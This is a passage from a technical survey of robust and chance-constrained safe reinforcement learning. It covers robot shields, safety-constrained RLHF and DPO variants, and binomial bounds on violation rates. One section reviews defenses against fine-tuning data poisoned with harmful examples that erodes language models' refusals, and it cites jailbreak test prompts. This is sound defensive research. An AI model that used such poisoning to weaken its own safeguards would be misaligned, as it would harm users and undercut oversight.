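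The worst-case distributions also differ. Suppose the cost is the number of centimeters by which the robot comes too close to something, and the distribution can be any in the 0.8 cm ball around its test runs. The worst case for the *average* cost moves a tiny share of runs very far into the unsafe set. This raises the average to nearly 0.8 cm but can leave almost every run safe. The worst case for the *violation probability* moves 4.5% of runs barely over the limit. A policy trained against the first distribution may have no particular protection against the second.

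A robust Bellman equation can also compute the violation probability itself. Let u(s) be the worst-case probability that a run from state s will break any limit:

**u(s) = 1 if a limit has been broken; otherwise u(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of E_P[ u(s′) ]**

The state has to include a record of whether a violation has already occurred, like the extra bit of memory that Cordiano and colleagues add. One record can cover all limits, so the constraint is joint.

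*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to build a *shield*, a safety mechanism that restricts which actions a learning agent may take. The shield tracks a violation budget, the probability of failure still allowed in the rest of the run. At each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a budget to every possible next state. Each budget must be at least the lowest worst-case violation probability achievable from that state, and the worst-case average of the new budgets must not exceed the current budget.

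Suppose the robot has a budget of 5% and is about to drive fast down an aisle. If a person appears, even the safest response fails with probability 20%. The operator estimates that a person appears 10% of the time, but the data are consistent with anything from 5% to 15%. The robust shield uses 15%, which leaves a budget of (5% − 0.15 × 20%)/0.85 = 2.35% for the case where the aisle stays clear. A shield that uses the 10% estimate leaves 3.33%. If the true figure is 15%, a robot with this larger budget fails with probability 0.85 × 3.33% + 0.15 × 20% = 5.83%, which exceeds the 5% limit.

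Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe for every distribution in the set. Under further conditions, and if the shield uses exact values for the lowest achievable risk, it also allows as much reward as the best safe policy earns. The safety guarantee also holds during training and, as with a projection layer, doesn't depend on the network's weights.

This approach requires a finite model of everything relevant to safety. For the robot, the model could be a coarse grid of distances and speeds, while the network still receives full camera images. The model's set of transition probabilities must be large enough to account for whatever details the grid leaves out.

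Estimating that set can take a lot of data. Suppose the model has 1,000 possible transitions and the operator wants 95% confidence in all of them together. If a dangerous transition never occurs in 1,000 samples, its probability could still be as high as 1.05%. If each of 100 steps carries this risk, the bound on the failure rate is 65%. With 20,000 samples, the bound falls to 5.2%, still slightly above a 5% tolerance. Knowing that some transitions are physically impossible helps a great deal, because the shield can ignore them.

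### Which shifts the tests covered

A robust method should do better under shift, but its guarantee applies only if the shift lies inside the ambiguity set. The published comparisons differ widely in this respect:

| Test | Difference between training and testing | Inside the set? | What the safety limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world (Ma and colleagues) | 20% of moves slip | Only if the radius exceeds 0.2 | Expected discounted violations |
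| Mountain Car (Ma and colleagues) | Gravity 20% stronger | No | Expected discounted steps above the speed limit |
| Taxi dispatch (Nguyen and colleagues) | Trained on 24 days, tested on the next 7 | Unknown | Charging power at every step |
| Shielding (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | None, but the model is estimated from samples | Yes, with 95% confidence | Probability of any violation in a run |

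In Mountain Car, the next state is deterministic, so stronger gravity moves all the probability from one state to another. The original and shifted distributions are about 1.41 apart in the norm that Ma and colleagues use, but the radius of their ambiguity set was 0.0002. They chose that radius by hand from five candidates because larger ones made the policy too cautious and smaller ones made it behave like the non-robust one. The lower cost under stronger gravity is useful evidence, but the ambiguity set does not explain it.

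In the taxi test, the radius was 0.3 on a scale that combines demand and travel times, and the main results don't include the distance between the training and test days. The main comparison also can't isolate the effect of the ambiguity set, because the standard learning method lacked both the ambiguity set and the solver. MAPPO, a standard method for training several agents together, also stayed within the limit, peaking at only about 3,000 kW, but it earned 45% less than the full system.

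The shielding experiments come closest to a controlled comparison, because both kinds of shield used estimated transition probabilities but only the robust kind allowed for estimation error. The experiments covered two versions each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout. Shields based on point estimates often missed it with small or moderate samples, though they frequently earned more reward. With few samples, the robust shields earned less reward, and in one version of Pacman they could not be built. With many samples, their reward came close to that of a shield given the true probabilities.

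These results also depend more on the proof than on the failure counts, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. A policy that fails in 10% of episodes would pass all 15 about a fifth of the time. The experiments did not test a change of conditions after the shield was built. An operator could widen the probability ranges to allow for such a change, but this would reduce the reward further.

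### When the network already fits every training case

A more basic objection to robust training applies to large networks. A Kullback–Leibler ball around the training data contains only reweightings of the recorded cases. If a network already has zero loss on every case, it also has zero loss under every reweighting. Its worst-case loss then equals its average loss, which leaves nothing for robust training to improve.

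Reweighting may not change the model that training produces. Consider a linear model with more weights than training cases. Suppose its weights start at zero and it is trained by gradient descent on squared error. Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, regardless of how much each case counts in the loss. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the cases. Ordinary and reweighted training therefore end at the same model, provided both fit all the data. Deep networks need not behave this simply, but the example shows that emphasizing rare cases can leave the final model unchanged.

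Regularization and early stopping can restore the effect by keeping the model from fitting everything. Suppose one weight w controls the robot's behavior on wet floors and should equal 1. If wet floors make up a share q of the training weight, their contribution to the loss is q(1 − w)². The table shows the remaining error, 1 − w, when training starts at w = 0:

| Training | Wet floors count 5% | Wet floors count 50% |
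|---|---|---|
| To the end, no penalty | 0 | 0 |
| To the end, with a penalty of 0.05w² | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Stopped at time 10, no penalty | 0.37 | 0.00005 |

Giving wet floors more weight in training changes the final policy only if there is a penalty or training stops early. Otherwise, training reaches the same policy sooner. The strength of the penalty or the stopping time can therefore matter as much as the radius of the ambiguity set, and a fair test of a robust method requires tuning them for the ordinary method too.

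The objection is strongest when training uses a fixed list of cases with known answers, as in image classification or preference training of language models. In reinforcement learning, some failures may be unavoidable for any policy, for instance if a floor is occasionally too slippery to stop on. The loss then never reaches zero, and the weight on those events continues to matter. But a policy that succeeds in all 50 simulated warehouse layouts is in the same position as the network that fits all its data. Changing how often each layout appears will not show where the policy would fail in a new one.

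A Wasserstein ball partly avoids the objection because the worst-case distribution can move the cases as well as reweight them. Suppose two policies are safe in all 100 training runs, but the first is 2 cm from failure in every run and the second is 16 cm from failure. Any reweighting of the runs gives both policies a violation probability of zero. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.8 cm, the worst-case violation probabilities are 0.8/2 = 40% and 0.8/16 = 5%, which gives a training signal that favors the second policy. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar advantage when two distributions barely overlap. Divergences may then provide almost no gradient, while a transport distance still reflects how far apart the distributions are.

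Training on changed cases only partly avoids the problem because a large enough network may fit those cases too. Once the search in step 3 of the training loop finds no harmful change, the robust objective provides no further training signal, even if the policy would still fail in new situations. The search is also limited to changes that are small under the chosen distance, so a poor distance for images or text weakens the training.

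In *Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness*, Akman, Saldi and Yüksel (2026) treat the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as time steps and the weights of each layer as the control chosen at that step. The robust version of the problem optimizes for the worst data distribution in a Wasserstein ball. They prove that a robust solution exists, that robust solutions approach ordinary ones as the ball shrinks, and that both satisfy the same bounds on performance beyond the training data. This suggests that robustness need not harm generalization, but does not show that it helps.

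Akman and colleagues give explicit bounds for a version of the model in which weights and data take only finitely many values, and these bounds carry over to the original model with an added approximation error. They also replace gradient descent with dynamic programming, which looks for the best weights one layer at a time. The number of possible settings grows exponentially with the number of weights in a layer, so nobody could train a full-sized transformer by searching through them all.

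## Chance constraints and ambiguity sets in language model training

A language model is also a policy, because it maps a prompt to a response. Developers commonly refine it with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer, and training then makes responses with high predicted scores more likely. A developer might want at most 5% of responses to be harmful, even after the mix of prompts changes. Current methods either limit harm on a fixed set of prompts or prepare for changes in the data without setting a safety limit.

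### Limits on average harm

Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023. It adds a *cost model*, which scores how harmful a response is, and maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of the cost during training. As with the robot's average intrusion, the average cost can stay below the threshold even when a few responses are very harmful, if many others are harmless.

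Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also criticize the cost model. It learns partly from comparisons, which push the scores of two harmless responses apart until one may count as harmful. It also reacts to keywords, and in one example it rates a refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal calls the request "dangerous and unethical".

They instead train a classifier on 2,500 labeled examples and replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty, λ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds its threshold. If rewards lie between 0 and R, setting λ = R/e ensures that the best policy's average cost exceeds the threshold by at most e, because the penalty for a larger excess would outweigh any possible gain in reward. Training may still fail to find the best policy.

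Human evaluators compared responses to 1,172 prompts and judged the new method's less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 59.5% of cases, counting ties as half. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into harmful responses, the classifier rated 106 of the new method's responses as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. The same classifier had guided the training, so the human comparison is stronger evidence.

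This is still a limit on an average. But the classifier outputs a probability of harm, and the average of accurate probabilities is the expected share of harmful responses. Limiting that average to 0.05 would come close to a chance constraint with a 5% tolerance, as long as the classifier stays accurate on the responses that training produces. HC-RLHF, another successor, also limits average cost but adds a safety test on held-out data.

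### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab limit a frequency directly. They consider a developer who fine-tunes a model on a new task, which can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. The developer also has a set of safety examples, each consisting of a prompt and a safe response. The *degradation* of example i is

**Δᵢ(θ) = log p₀(response | prompt) − log p_θ(response | prompt)**

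Here p₀ is the reference model before fine-tuning, and p_θ is the model with its current weights θ. A degradation Δᵢ of 0.1 means the safe response has become about 9.5% less likely. The chance constraint allows at most a share ε of the examples to degrade by more than a threshold τ. The main experiments use ε = 5% and τ = 0.1. Each example has only one safety margin, τ − Δᵢ, so the constraint is not joint.

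The number of violations gives training no useful gradient, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a gradual upper bound, similar to the 5 cm ramp for the robot's margins:

**(1/n) · Σ max(1 + b(Δᵢ − τ), 0) ≤ ε**

Unlike that ramp, this one keeps rising above 1 as the degradation grows.

The experiments set the slope b to 10. With τ = 0.1, each term becomes max(10Δᵢ, 0), and the constraint requires the average of max(Δᵢ, 0) to be at most 0.005. So in practice the method also limits an average, which implies the frequency limit by Markov's inequality. Unlike with an ordinary average limit, improvements on some examples can't offset degradation on others.

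This bound is much stricter than the chance constraint it replaces. If 2 of 100 examples degrade by 0.3 and the rest don't degrade, the average degradation is 0.006 and the model fails the bound, although only 2% of examples exceed the threshold. A model that degrades by 0.006 on every example also fails, although no example exceeds the threshold. Because the bound's slope is constant, the gradients of slightly and badly degraded examples get the same weight. Entesari and Fazlyab also describe an exponential bound, which gives the worst examples more weight.

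### Projecting each training step

Let g(θ) be the left-hand side of the bound minus ε, so that the bound holds when g ≤ 0. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction d₀ that lowers the task loss fastest. The method allows only directions d with

**∇g · d ≤ −κg**

where κ is a positive constant. If g is negative, the step may increase it somewhat. If g is positive, the step has to reduce it. The permitted directions form a *half-space*, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the closest permitted direction to d₀ has a simple formula:

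**d = d₀ − λ∇g,  λ = max(0, (∇g · d₀ + κg) / ‖∇g‖²)**

Suppose there are two weights, with d₀ = (3, 4), ∇g = (0, 1), g = −0.05 and κ = 10. The condition limits the second component to 0.5, so the method changes the step to (3, 0.5). The first component does not affect safety, so it stays the same.

The experiments set κ to the inverse of the step size. A single step may then use up all the remaining slack, and if the bound is already violated, the step must remove the entire violation, to a first-order approximation.

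This method projects the step rather than the weights. With exact gradients and infinitely small steps, a model that starts within the bound stays within it. A finite step can leave the safe set because the gradient doesn't capture curvature. For example, a point on the edge of a disc of radius 1 that moves 0.1 along the tangent ends up about 1.005 from the center. The experiments also use the AdamW optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight and mixes in earlier gradients, so the final update may violate the half-space condition even if the projected direction satisfied it.

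Noisy estimates are a larger problem, as they would be for the robot. Each step estimates g and its gradient from 10 of the 5,000 safety examples. If 8% of the examples have degraded by exactly 0.1 and all the others have improved slightly, the model violates the bound, but about 43% of batches contain no degraded example. In those batches, the estimated gradient of g is zero, so the method makes no correction.

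Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the guarantee requires exact values, and suggest adding a buffer to the estimate of g. The buffer strengthens the correction when a batch contains degraded examples, but when a batch contains none, the gradient is still zero and the correction has no direction. Larger batches would help, but estimating a 5% violation rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 examples.

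Even with exact values, the constraint covers only the 5,000 examples in the safety set. There is no ambiguity set, so the guarantee does not extend to other prompts.

### Results on poisoned fine-tuning data

The experiments used Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model was first aligned by training on the 5,000 safe responses, then fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The other half came from one of three tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2), sorting news articles (AG News) or solving school math problems (GSM8K). A separate classifier judged the models' responses to 700 new harmful prompts.

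The main comparison included seven other defenses. Vaccine and Booster change the initial safety training. Lisa alternates between task and safety training. SafeGrad, AsFT and SaLoRA modify or penalize unsafe update directions, and SafeLoRA corrects the weights after fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab separately report an eighth defense, Antibody, which acts before and during fine-tuning.

Each cell in the table gives the share of harmful responses, followed by the task accuracy.

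| | Qwen 4B, sentiment | Qwen 4B, math | Qwen 9B, math | Llama 8B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% / 91.5% | 43.0% / 28.0% | 43.4% / 38.0% | 55.3% / 18.5% |
| After safety training | 35.0% / 94.0% | 35.0% / 17.0% | 54.6% / 25.0% | 78.6% / 17.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% / 97.3% | 63.7% / 63.3% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 89.4% / 35.5% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% / 96.7% | 49.5% / 54.2% | 61.3% / 31.7% | 82.4% / 35.8% |
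| SafeLoRA | 36.3% / 95.2% | 35.8% / 13.5% | 50.1% / 25.8% | 77.8% / 17.3% |
| AsFT | 37.1% / 95.2% | 34.8% / 13.8% | 52.9% / 23.5% | 79.6% / 20.5% |
| Antibody | 27.3% / 86.7% | 51.9% / 38.3% | 49.2% / 51.0% | 72.1% / 33.3% |
| Chance-constrained | 34.0% / 95.7% | 36.0% / 26.7% | 54.8% / 32.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% |

The chance-constrained method kept the share of harmful responses within about one percentage point of the aligned model's in all nine combinations of model and task, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 11 to 29 points. The protection also held at different levels of poisoning. On the sentiment task with Qwen 4B, raising the harmful share of the data from 5% to 50% increased harmful responses from 31.1% to 34.0% with the chance-constrained method and from 42.5% to 54.6% with ordinary fine-tuning.

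Preserving the aligned model is only useful if that model is safe. For Qwen 9B and Llama, the initial safety training had increased harmful responses, and the method preserved that worse state. A 5% tolerance limits the share of safety examples that get worse, so a model can meet it and still give harmful responses 79% of the time. The published tables don't give the share of safety examples that degraded by more than 0.1, so the results don't show whether the constraint held.

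Antibody had fewer harmful responses in eight of the nine combinations, partly because its own safety training produced a safer starting point. Fine-tuning the safer Qwen 4B model on the sentiment task with the chance-constrained method raised harmful responses from 20.4% to 37.8%, while Antibody's own fine-tuning method kept them to 27.3%. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the probability of the listed safe responses does not capture all of the added safety, and that this starting point may need a stricter threshold.

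The method takes about twice as long per step as ordinary fine-tuning, because it needs a second gradient for the safety examples. It can also limit learning, as it did for Qwen 4B on math. SafeLoRA and AsFT had similar harm rates there but limited learning even more.

### Constraining the whole cost distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the entire cost distribution of the trained model with that of a reference model. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses *first-order stochastic dominance*, which in its full form would require every quantile of the new cost distribution to be at or below the matching quantile of the reference. The trained model would then be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. This amounts to a chance constraint at every cost level, where the tolerance is the reference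 model's probability of exceeding that cost.

The constraint that RAD uses in training is weaker:

**∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_θ(q), 0) dq ≥ c**

Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, and c is the required improvement, set to 10 in the experiments. The integral adds up the improvements at quantiles where the cost fell and leaves out the quantiles where it rose. Suppose every response of the reference model has cost 0, and a new model has cost −20 in 90% of responses and 50 in the other 10%. The new model scores 0.9 × 20 = 18, which satisfies the constraint even though a tenth of its responses are much more harmful.

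Weighting the quantiles can address this. Equal weights give the average cost, and putting all the weight on the highest quantiles gives CVaR. If all the weight is on the worst 10% of responses, the new model in the example scores zero and fails. Other weightings increase gradually toward the worst responses.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each version. They used the cost model that had guided the training to measure the share of safe responses. They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, where GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful.

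| Version | Safe responses | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, a single quantile | 88% | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, worst responses only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

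The version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, so the gains came from emphasizing the worst responses, not from using the whole distribution alone. By the reward model's scores, the power and exponential versions were also about as helpful as Safe RLHF, while the CVaR version was less helpful. RAD did better on HarmBench, which tests a distribution shift, but RAD has no ambiguity set and so offers no guarantee for other prompts.

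### Robust preference training

Most methods with ambiguity sets build on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO computes a score m, which rises when training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. It then minimizes the average of log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) places an ambiguity set around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and preferences. The Kullback–Leibler version gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(loss/T), where T is a chosen constant. With T = 0.05, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty for losses that change steeply with the input.

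In the paper's most direct test of preference shift, models trained on preferences that favored text expressing fear were evaluated as the preference moved toward anger. Ordinary DPO lost much of its performance, while both robust versions remained stable, but the paper shows these results only as curves. It does give scores for benchmarks of general abilities, which do not measure safety under shift. The Kullback–Leibler version raised the instruction-following score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.62 to as much as 0.75, but lowered its score on multistep reasoning from 0.44 to 0.36 or less.

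Robustness can also require more data. For a simplified class of policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust weights shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. At these rates, halving the error takes 16 times as many pairs instead of 4. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could establish the faster rate for the robust method.

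Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, focus on changes in the mix of prompts. They apply a total variation ball to the reward model, the policy and DPO. In each batch, the method finds the worst permitted weights and trains on those. With ten examples and a radius of 0.1, it moves the easiest example's weight to the hardest, doubling the hardest example's weight. The method only reweights recorded prompts, so an unrecorded attack never enters training. Mandal and colleagues report better average performance on two datasets not used for training, especially on reasoning.

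### Separate radii for three kinds of shift

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses separate radii for changes in the mix of user groups, in the prompts and in people's preferences. It gives more weight to groups with high losses, and it searches for small changes to prompt embeddings that increase the loss.

The preference part has a simple formula. If up to a share ρ of the preference labels may flip, the worst-case loss for a pair with a positive score is

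**(1 − ρ) log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ρ log(1 + eᵐ) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ρm**

Increasing m always reduces the ordinary DPO loss. The robust loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.94 for ρ = 5%, so making the model more confident than that increases the loss.

Jian and Yang tested the method on Qwen-2.5-0.5B. The table gives the average accuracy in predicting preferences, followed by the accuracy for the worst group.

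| Change at test time | DPO | Wasserstein DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 77.8% | 84.9% / 84.1% | 87.0% / 85.1% |
| Mix of groups | 81.8% / 76.2% | 82.7% / 78.9% | 84.6% / 81.7% |
| Synonyms in prompts | 83.2% / 77.0% | 85.1% / 82.2% | 85.5% / 82.6% |
| Preferences | 82.9% / 78.2% | 84.0% / 81.5% | 85.4% / 82.3% |
| All three | 82.6% / 76.4% | 84.2% / 78.8% | 85.3% / 79.9% |

TPO's average accuracy was only 0.1 points higher than DPO's without a shift but 2.3 to 2.8 points higher with one, as expected of a robust method. In the worst group, however, TPO's advantage was largest without a shift, at 7.3 points, so part of the benefit comes from treating the groups more evenly. The gains also depend on the model. On Llama-3.2-1B, Wasserstein DPO had lower average accuracy than ordinary DPO in all five conditions.

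### When the reward itself is uncertain

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) therefore place the ambiguity set around the rewards and keep the prompts fixed. They minimize worst-case *regret*, the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for the same possible rewards.

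Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with estimated rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the errors in these estimates may total up to 2. Maximizing the worst-case reward gives the top two responses 50% probability each. Minimizing the worst-case regret gives them 75% and 25%. The first policy spreads probability evenly between them, so it depends less on any one estimate, while the second relies more on the estimated ranking.

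In tests with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a separate reward model scored how much each method improved the responses. Each method's highest gain was 1.43 for regret optimization, 1.27 for the standard method it modifies and 0.79 for optimizing the worst-case reward. Too much pessimism can thus do more harm than the errors it is meant to prevent. Regret is a natural objective for helpfulness but does not replace a safety limit, since a policy can have low regret and still be dangerous if every alternative is also dangerous.

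### What a combined method would require

None of these papers combines a chance constraint with an ambiguity set. Using the degradation measure of Entesari and Fazlyab, the combined constraint would be

**P( Δ(θ; x, y) > τ ) ≤ ε  for every P in 𝒜**

where x is a prompt and y its safe response. With several safety limits, Δ − τ would become the largest excess over any of them, which would make the constraint joint.

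Adding a total variation ball tightens the constraint without making training steps slower. At a radius of 0.02, a 5% tolerance becomes 3%, so the limit on the average positive degradation falls from 0.005 to 0.003. The loss of accuracy may be small on easy tasks. On the sentiment task, accuracy stayed between 92% and 93% as the tolerance varied from 1% to 20%. Accuracy on math could fall more, because the constraint already limits learning there.

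The designer should apply the ball to the share of violations rather than to the gradual upper bound used in training. Moving 2% of the probability to an example with a degradation of 5 would add only 2 percentage points to the share of violations, but it would add 0.02 × 10 × 5 = 1 to the upper bound, far more than any tolerance. The protection is also limited, because a radius of 0.05 would use up the whole tolerance.

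A Wasserstein ball could protect against reworded prompts but requires a margin. Suppose the degradation rises by at most L per unit of distance between prompts, and that the safe response stays the same. If prompts move by an average distance of at most r, at most a share r/s of them can move further than s. The others can exceed the threshold only if their original degradation was above τ − Ls. Therefore

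**P(Δ > τ) ≤ P₀(Δ > τ − Ls) + r/s**

where P₀ is the nominal distribution and P is any distribution in the ball. With L = 0.4, s = 0.1 and r = 0.002, the threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.06 and the tolerance from 5% to 3%. If the slope b is adjusted to 1/0.06, the average positive degradation may be at most 0.0018, just over a third of the original limit.

A reliable value of L is hard to obtain for a large model. The alternative is to search for harmful changes to each prompt's embedding, as TPO does. Each search step needs a gradient through both the current model and the reference model, because degradation is measured by comparing the two. Three search steps would add six gradient calculations to the two that the chance-constrained method already needs, so training would take roughly eight times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. A small change to the embedding also may not correspond to any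 prompt that a person could write. Even a real rewording may make a harmful request harmless, in which case the model should no longer refuse it.

Neither ball corrects a poor measure of safety. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest, as future work, scoring the model's own responses. If a violation meant a harmful response, the same reduction from 5% to 3% would cover changes in the mix of prompts and would apply to the responses users see. Training would then require generating new responses to the safety prompts at every step, which takes much longer than scoring stored ones, and a judge that reliably recognizes harmful responses.

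## Bounding the violation probability of a finished policy

Once training ends, nobody has to search for good weights any more. The policy is fixed, and under given conditions it breaks a limit in some fixed share of runs. Bounding that share takes no convexity and no formula for the margins, because a test only has to count failures. The same test works for a small table, a deep network or a policy that the operator can reach only through a remote interface. The procedure has five steps:

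1. Freeze the policy, including any layer that corrects its outputs.
2. Draw fresh, independent test runs from the nominal distribution.
3. Count the runs that break a limit, and compute an upper bound on the nominal violation probability.
4. Add an allowance for distribution shift.
5. Accept the policy if the total is at most ε.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of this kind for policies from vendors who keep the weights secret. A run counts as failed if it exceeds its safety budget or does not complete its task, so a robot that never leaves its charging station would fail every run.

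### The exact binomial bound

If each of N independent runs fails with probability p, the number of failures k follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of p that solves

**P(at most k failures in N runs; p) = β**

Any larger p would produce so few failures with a probability below β. At β = 5%, the bound is at or above the true rate in at least 95% of tests, for every N and every true rate. If no run fails, the equation becomes (1 − p)ᴺ = β, and the bound is

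**p = 1 − β^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/β)/N**

which is about 3/N at 95% confidence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds back to Clopper and Pearson's work in 1934.

With no failures in 3,000 runs, the bound is 0.0998%. For the warehouse robot, which passed all 100 test runs, it is 2.95%. A single failure in those 100 runs would have raised it to 4.66%. The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, has zero width when there are no failures, so it would give a violation rate of exactly 0% even after just ten runs without a failure. GS and colleagues reject this interval because it is unreliable when the true rate is close to 0 or 1.

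### How many runs a strict tolerance needs

The table gives the number of runs needed to show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is within the tolerance. These numbers do not account for distribution shift.

| Tolerance | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

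A policy's true violation rate has to be well below the tolerance for the policy to pass reliably. If the robot's true violation rate were 0.05%, half of a 0.1% tolerance, it would get through 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. At a true rate of 0.01%, it would do so 74% of the time.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion takes about three billion failure-free runs. At one run per minute, that is 5,700 years. Proofs can reduce the number. Suppose an engineer can prove that a robot breaks no limit when nobody comes within five meters of it, and nobody does in 90% of runs. Failures can then occur only in the other 10%, so showing a rate of at most 1% there is enough for 0.1% overall. That takes 299 runs with people nearby instead of 2,995 ordinary ones.

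Another way to save runs is *multilevel splitting*, which divides a rare failure into stages. If near misses occur in 1% of runs and 10% of those near misses end in a violation, the violation rate is 0.1%, and both factors are much easier to measure than their product. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* dates the idea to as early as 1951. The method requires a simulator that can restart runs from situations in which near misses really happen.

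### Adding the allowance for shift

A total variation allowance of 0.02 adds two percentage points to the bound on the violation probability. After 3,000 clean runs the bound is 2.1%, nearly all of it from the allowance, and ten times as many runs would lower it only to 2.01%. The policy easily meets a 5% tolerance, but no amount of testing could show that it meets a 1% tolerance, because the allowance alone is 2%. The robot's 100 runs give 2.95% + 2% = 4.95%, just under the 5% tolerance.

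More tests do help if the allowance is a Kullback–Leibler ball. At a radius of 0.02, going from 3,000 to 30,000 clean runs lowers the worst-case violation probability from 1.24% to 0.63%, because an opponent who can only reweight recorded kinds of events cannot raise that probability as far when violations are rarer to begin with.

A Wasserstein allowance needs each run's distance to the unsafe set. The sorted-distance calculation treats the recorded runs as the true distribution, so it still needs a correction for sampling error. A cruder bound avoids the problem. Before testing, the operator picks a cutoff R and counts every run within distance R of the unsafe set as a failure. The argument for reworded prompts then applies here too, with r as the largest average distance by which the shift moves a run:

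**violation probability in use ≤ P₀(distance ≤ R) + r/R**

where P₀ is the nominal distribution. The first term is a single probability, so the binomial bound covers it however many random quantities there are.

Suppose the operator had chosen R = 12 cm. None of the robot's 100 runs came that close, so the first term is at most 2.95%. A shift of 0.2 cm adds 0.2/12 = 1.67%, for a total of 4.62%. The robot passes, and would pass up to a radius of 0.25 cm. That is well below the 0.9 cm from the sorted distances, but it allows for sampling error. The robot would have failed if the ball had been made wide enough to contain the true distribution. More runs can allow a larger radius. If 30 of 3,000 runs came within a preselected cutoff of 14 cm, the first term would be about 1.36%, and the robot would pass up to about 0.51 cm.

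### Distances when a deep network steers

If the shift is in camera images or floor friction instead of margins, dividing each margin by its Lipschitz constant L, the most it can fall per unit change in the input, again gives a safe lower bound on the distance. With L = 10 cm per unit, the robot's cutoff of 12 cm becomes 1.2 units, and its tolerable radius falls from 0.25 to 0.025 units because the radius is inversely proportional to L.

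The easiest way to get L for a network is to multiply together the largest amplification of each layer. The result is valid but can be very loose. For example, suppose a network's first layer makes two copies of a number and its second layer subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always zero, so the smallest valid L is zero, but each layer can amplify its input by √2, so the product is 2. For ten layers that can each double a signal, the product is 1,024, even if the smallest valid L is far lower. Computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard even for two layers.

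The robot's margin also depends on a whole run, not on one output. A small difference that can grow by 5% per step can grow about 130-fold over 100 steps. A bound for the network alone does not account for this growth, which also depends on the robot and its surroundings.

*Randomized smoothing* needs no access to the network's layers, so it has no built-in limit on network size. The designer runs the policy on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and uses the most common output. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and that output has probability at least p, no change to the input shorter than σ · z can alter the most common output, where z is the standard normal quantile at p. If 100,000 noisy copies all give the same output, p is at least 99.993% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A million copies would only extend it to about 4.35σ. The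 noise itself can make the policy worse, and 100,000 evaluations per decision is a lot of computation for a moving robot.

GS and colleagues describe ReCePS, which uses smoothing to certify a policy's total reward over a run. They note that it does not cover the joint probability of finishing the task and staying safe. They also consider it computationally intractable to prove that a black-box neural policy never makes an error.

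Attack searches look for a small input change that makes the policy fail. Any attack they find gives only an upper bound on the distance, because a shorter attack may exist. They can therefore reject a policy but never certify one. In the sorted-distance test at a radius of 0.8 cm and a 5% tolerance, the five smallest distances must average at least 16 cm. If a search finds attacks on five runs that average 15 cm, the policy fails the test. If the search finds nothing below 30 cm, that may be evidence that the policy is safe, but it doesn't prove that the policy passes, because the search may have missed shorter attacks.

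### A controller that limits the shift

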